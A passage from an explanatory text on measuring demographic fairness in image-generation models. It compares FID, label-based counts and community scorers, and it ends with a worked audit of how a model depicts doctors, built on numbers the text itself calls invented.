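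A community scorer rates one picture at a time, so a model that produced the same excellent picture of a blind teacher 250 times would score very well despite the lack of variety. Scorers therefore can't replace counts or FID, though neither of those would show that a community finds a picture demeaning.

### What FID can register without labels

One advantage of FID over these measures is that it needs no demographic labels for a neutral prompt, so researchers don't have to choose racial categories or assign generated faces to them. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), a study of methods that reconstruct sharp pictures from blurry ones, proves that one common standard of equal representation depends strongly on the choice of groups. The paper describes this as a particular problem for race, because racial categories are often ambiguous.

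FID also avoids demographic classifiers that make more mistakes for some groups than for others. A researcher who wants a score for each group loses this advantage, because they must sort the images by group, either with a classifier, as in Perera and Patel's study, or by a prompt that the model may not follow.

FID may detect differences that nobody thought to label. For example, if generated nurses never wear glasses, an audit that counts only gender, race and age will miss the difference, but FID might pick it up.

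There is some evidence that FID can reflect differences in composition and category shares without using labels for them. It registered the shift towards simpler compositions that Lee and Kim found in Stable Diffusion's pictures. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with animals and vehicles, a training penalty for unequal shares improved FID from 11.13 to 10.30. However, those categories are close to the ones Inception-v3 learned, whereas Kabra and Balakrishnan found that its features hardly respond to wrinkles.

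FID can miss the absence of a small group. About 4% of the people in FFHQ are Black. Suppose a generator matches FFHQ in every other way but never produces a Black person. Even if pictures of Black people and everyone else are 60 points apart, the top of Jain and colleagues' range, the change in the average features adds only 0.04² × 60, or about 0.1 points. The change in spread would also add something, but the total could easily go unnoticed in a score like 164. Counting the Black people in each set would show the drop from 4% to zero.

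Identifying what differs between two sets of images also requires labels of a kind, since Lee and Kim had to choose their list of concepts beforehand. A low FID is poor evidence that the labels missed nothing, but an unexpectedly high one is a good reason to look through the images for something they missed.

### An audit of one occupation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the measures can be used together. A developer is auditing how its model depicts doctors in a country where 40% of doctors are women, and has decided that the pictures should match the workforce.

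The auditor generates 500 pictures for "a doctor" using several wordings of the prompt, because Teo and colleagues found that small changes in wording can produce very different gender shares. A classifier labels 28% of the people as women. On hand-labelled pictures, it is right for 90% of women and 98% of men, so the corrected share of women is (0.28 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 30%.

The auditor also generates 500 pictures each for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", and removes any that show the wrong gender. People who don't know the purpose of the study rate the rest for drawing errors and perceived age. For FID, the auditor compares 250 pictures of each gender with 250 search results for the same words. To estimate the floor, the auditor compares two separate sets of 250 search results.

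| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears when the prompt doesn't name a gender? | Corrected count | 30% women, with a margin of error of about 4 points |
| Does this match the workforce? | Fairness discrepancy from the 40% target | 0.15, with too few women |
| Does it match image search? | Hand count of 250 search results | 32% women in the search results |
| Does the model draw women and men equally well? | Pictures with visible errors | 12% for women, 7% for men |
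| Does it show them at similar ages? | People who look under 35 | 64% of women, 31% of men |
| How closely do the pictures resemble search results? | FID for each gender | 150 for women, 130 for men |
| How far apart are two sets of search results? | FID floor | 85 for women, 70 for men |

The count shows that the model draws fewer women than the developer's target, but about as many as image search returns. The ratings show a quality disparity of 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The ages show a stereotype that would not show up in the overall share of women or the error rate.

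FID is 20 points worse for women, but the floor is also 15 points higher, so much of the gap may come from more varied search results. The auditor crops every picture to the face and computes FID again. The gap almost disappears, which suggests that its source is outside the face. The auditor then looks through the pictures and finds that most of the errors are in the women's hands.

The developer then repairs the hands and adjusts the model until a new count shows that 40% of its doctors are women, which meets the target. FID against the search results for "a doctor" wouldn't show this, because women are still only 32% of the doctors in those results.
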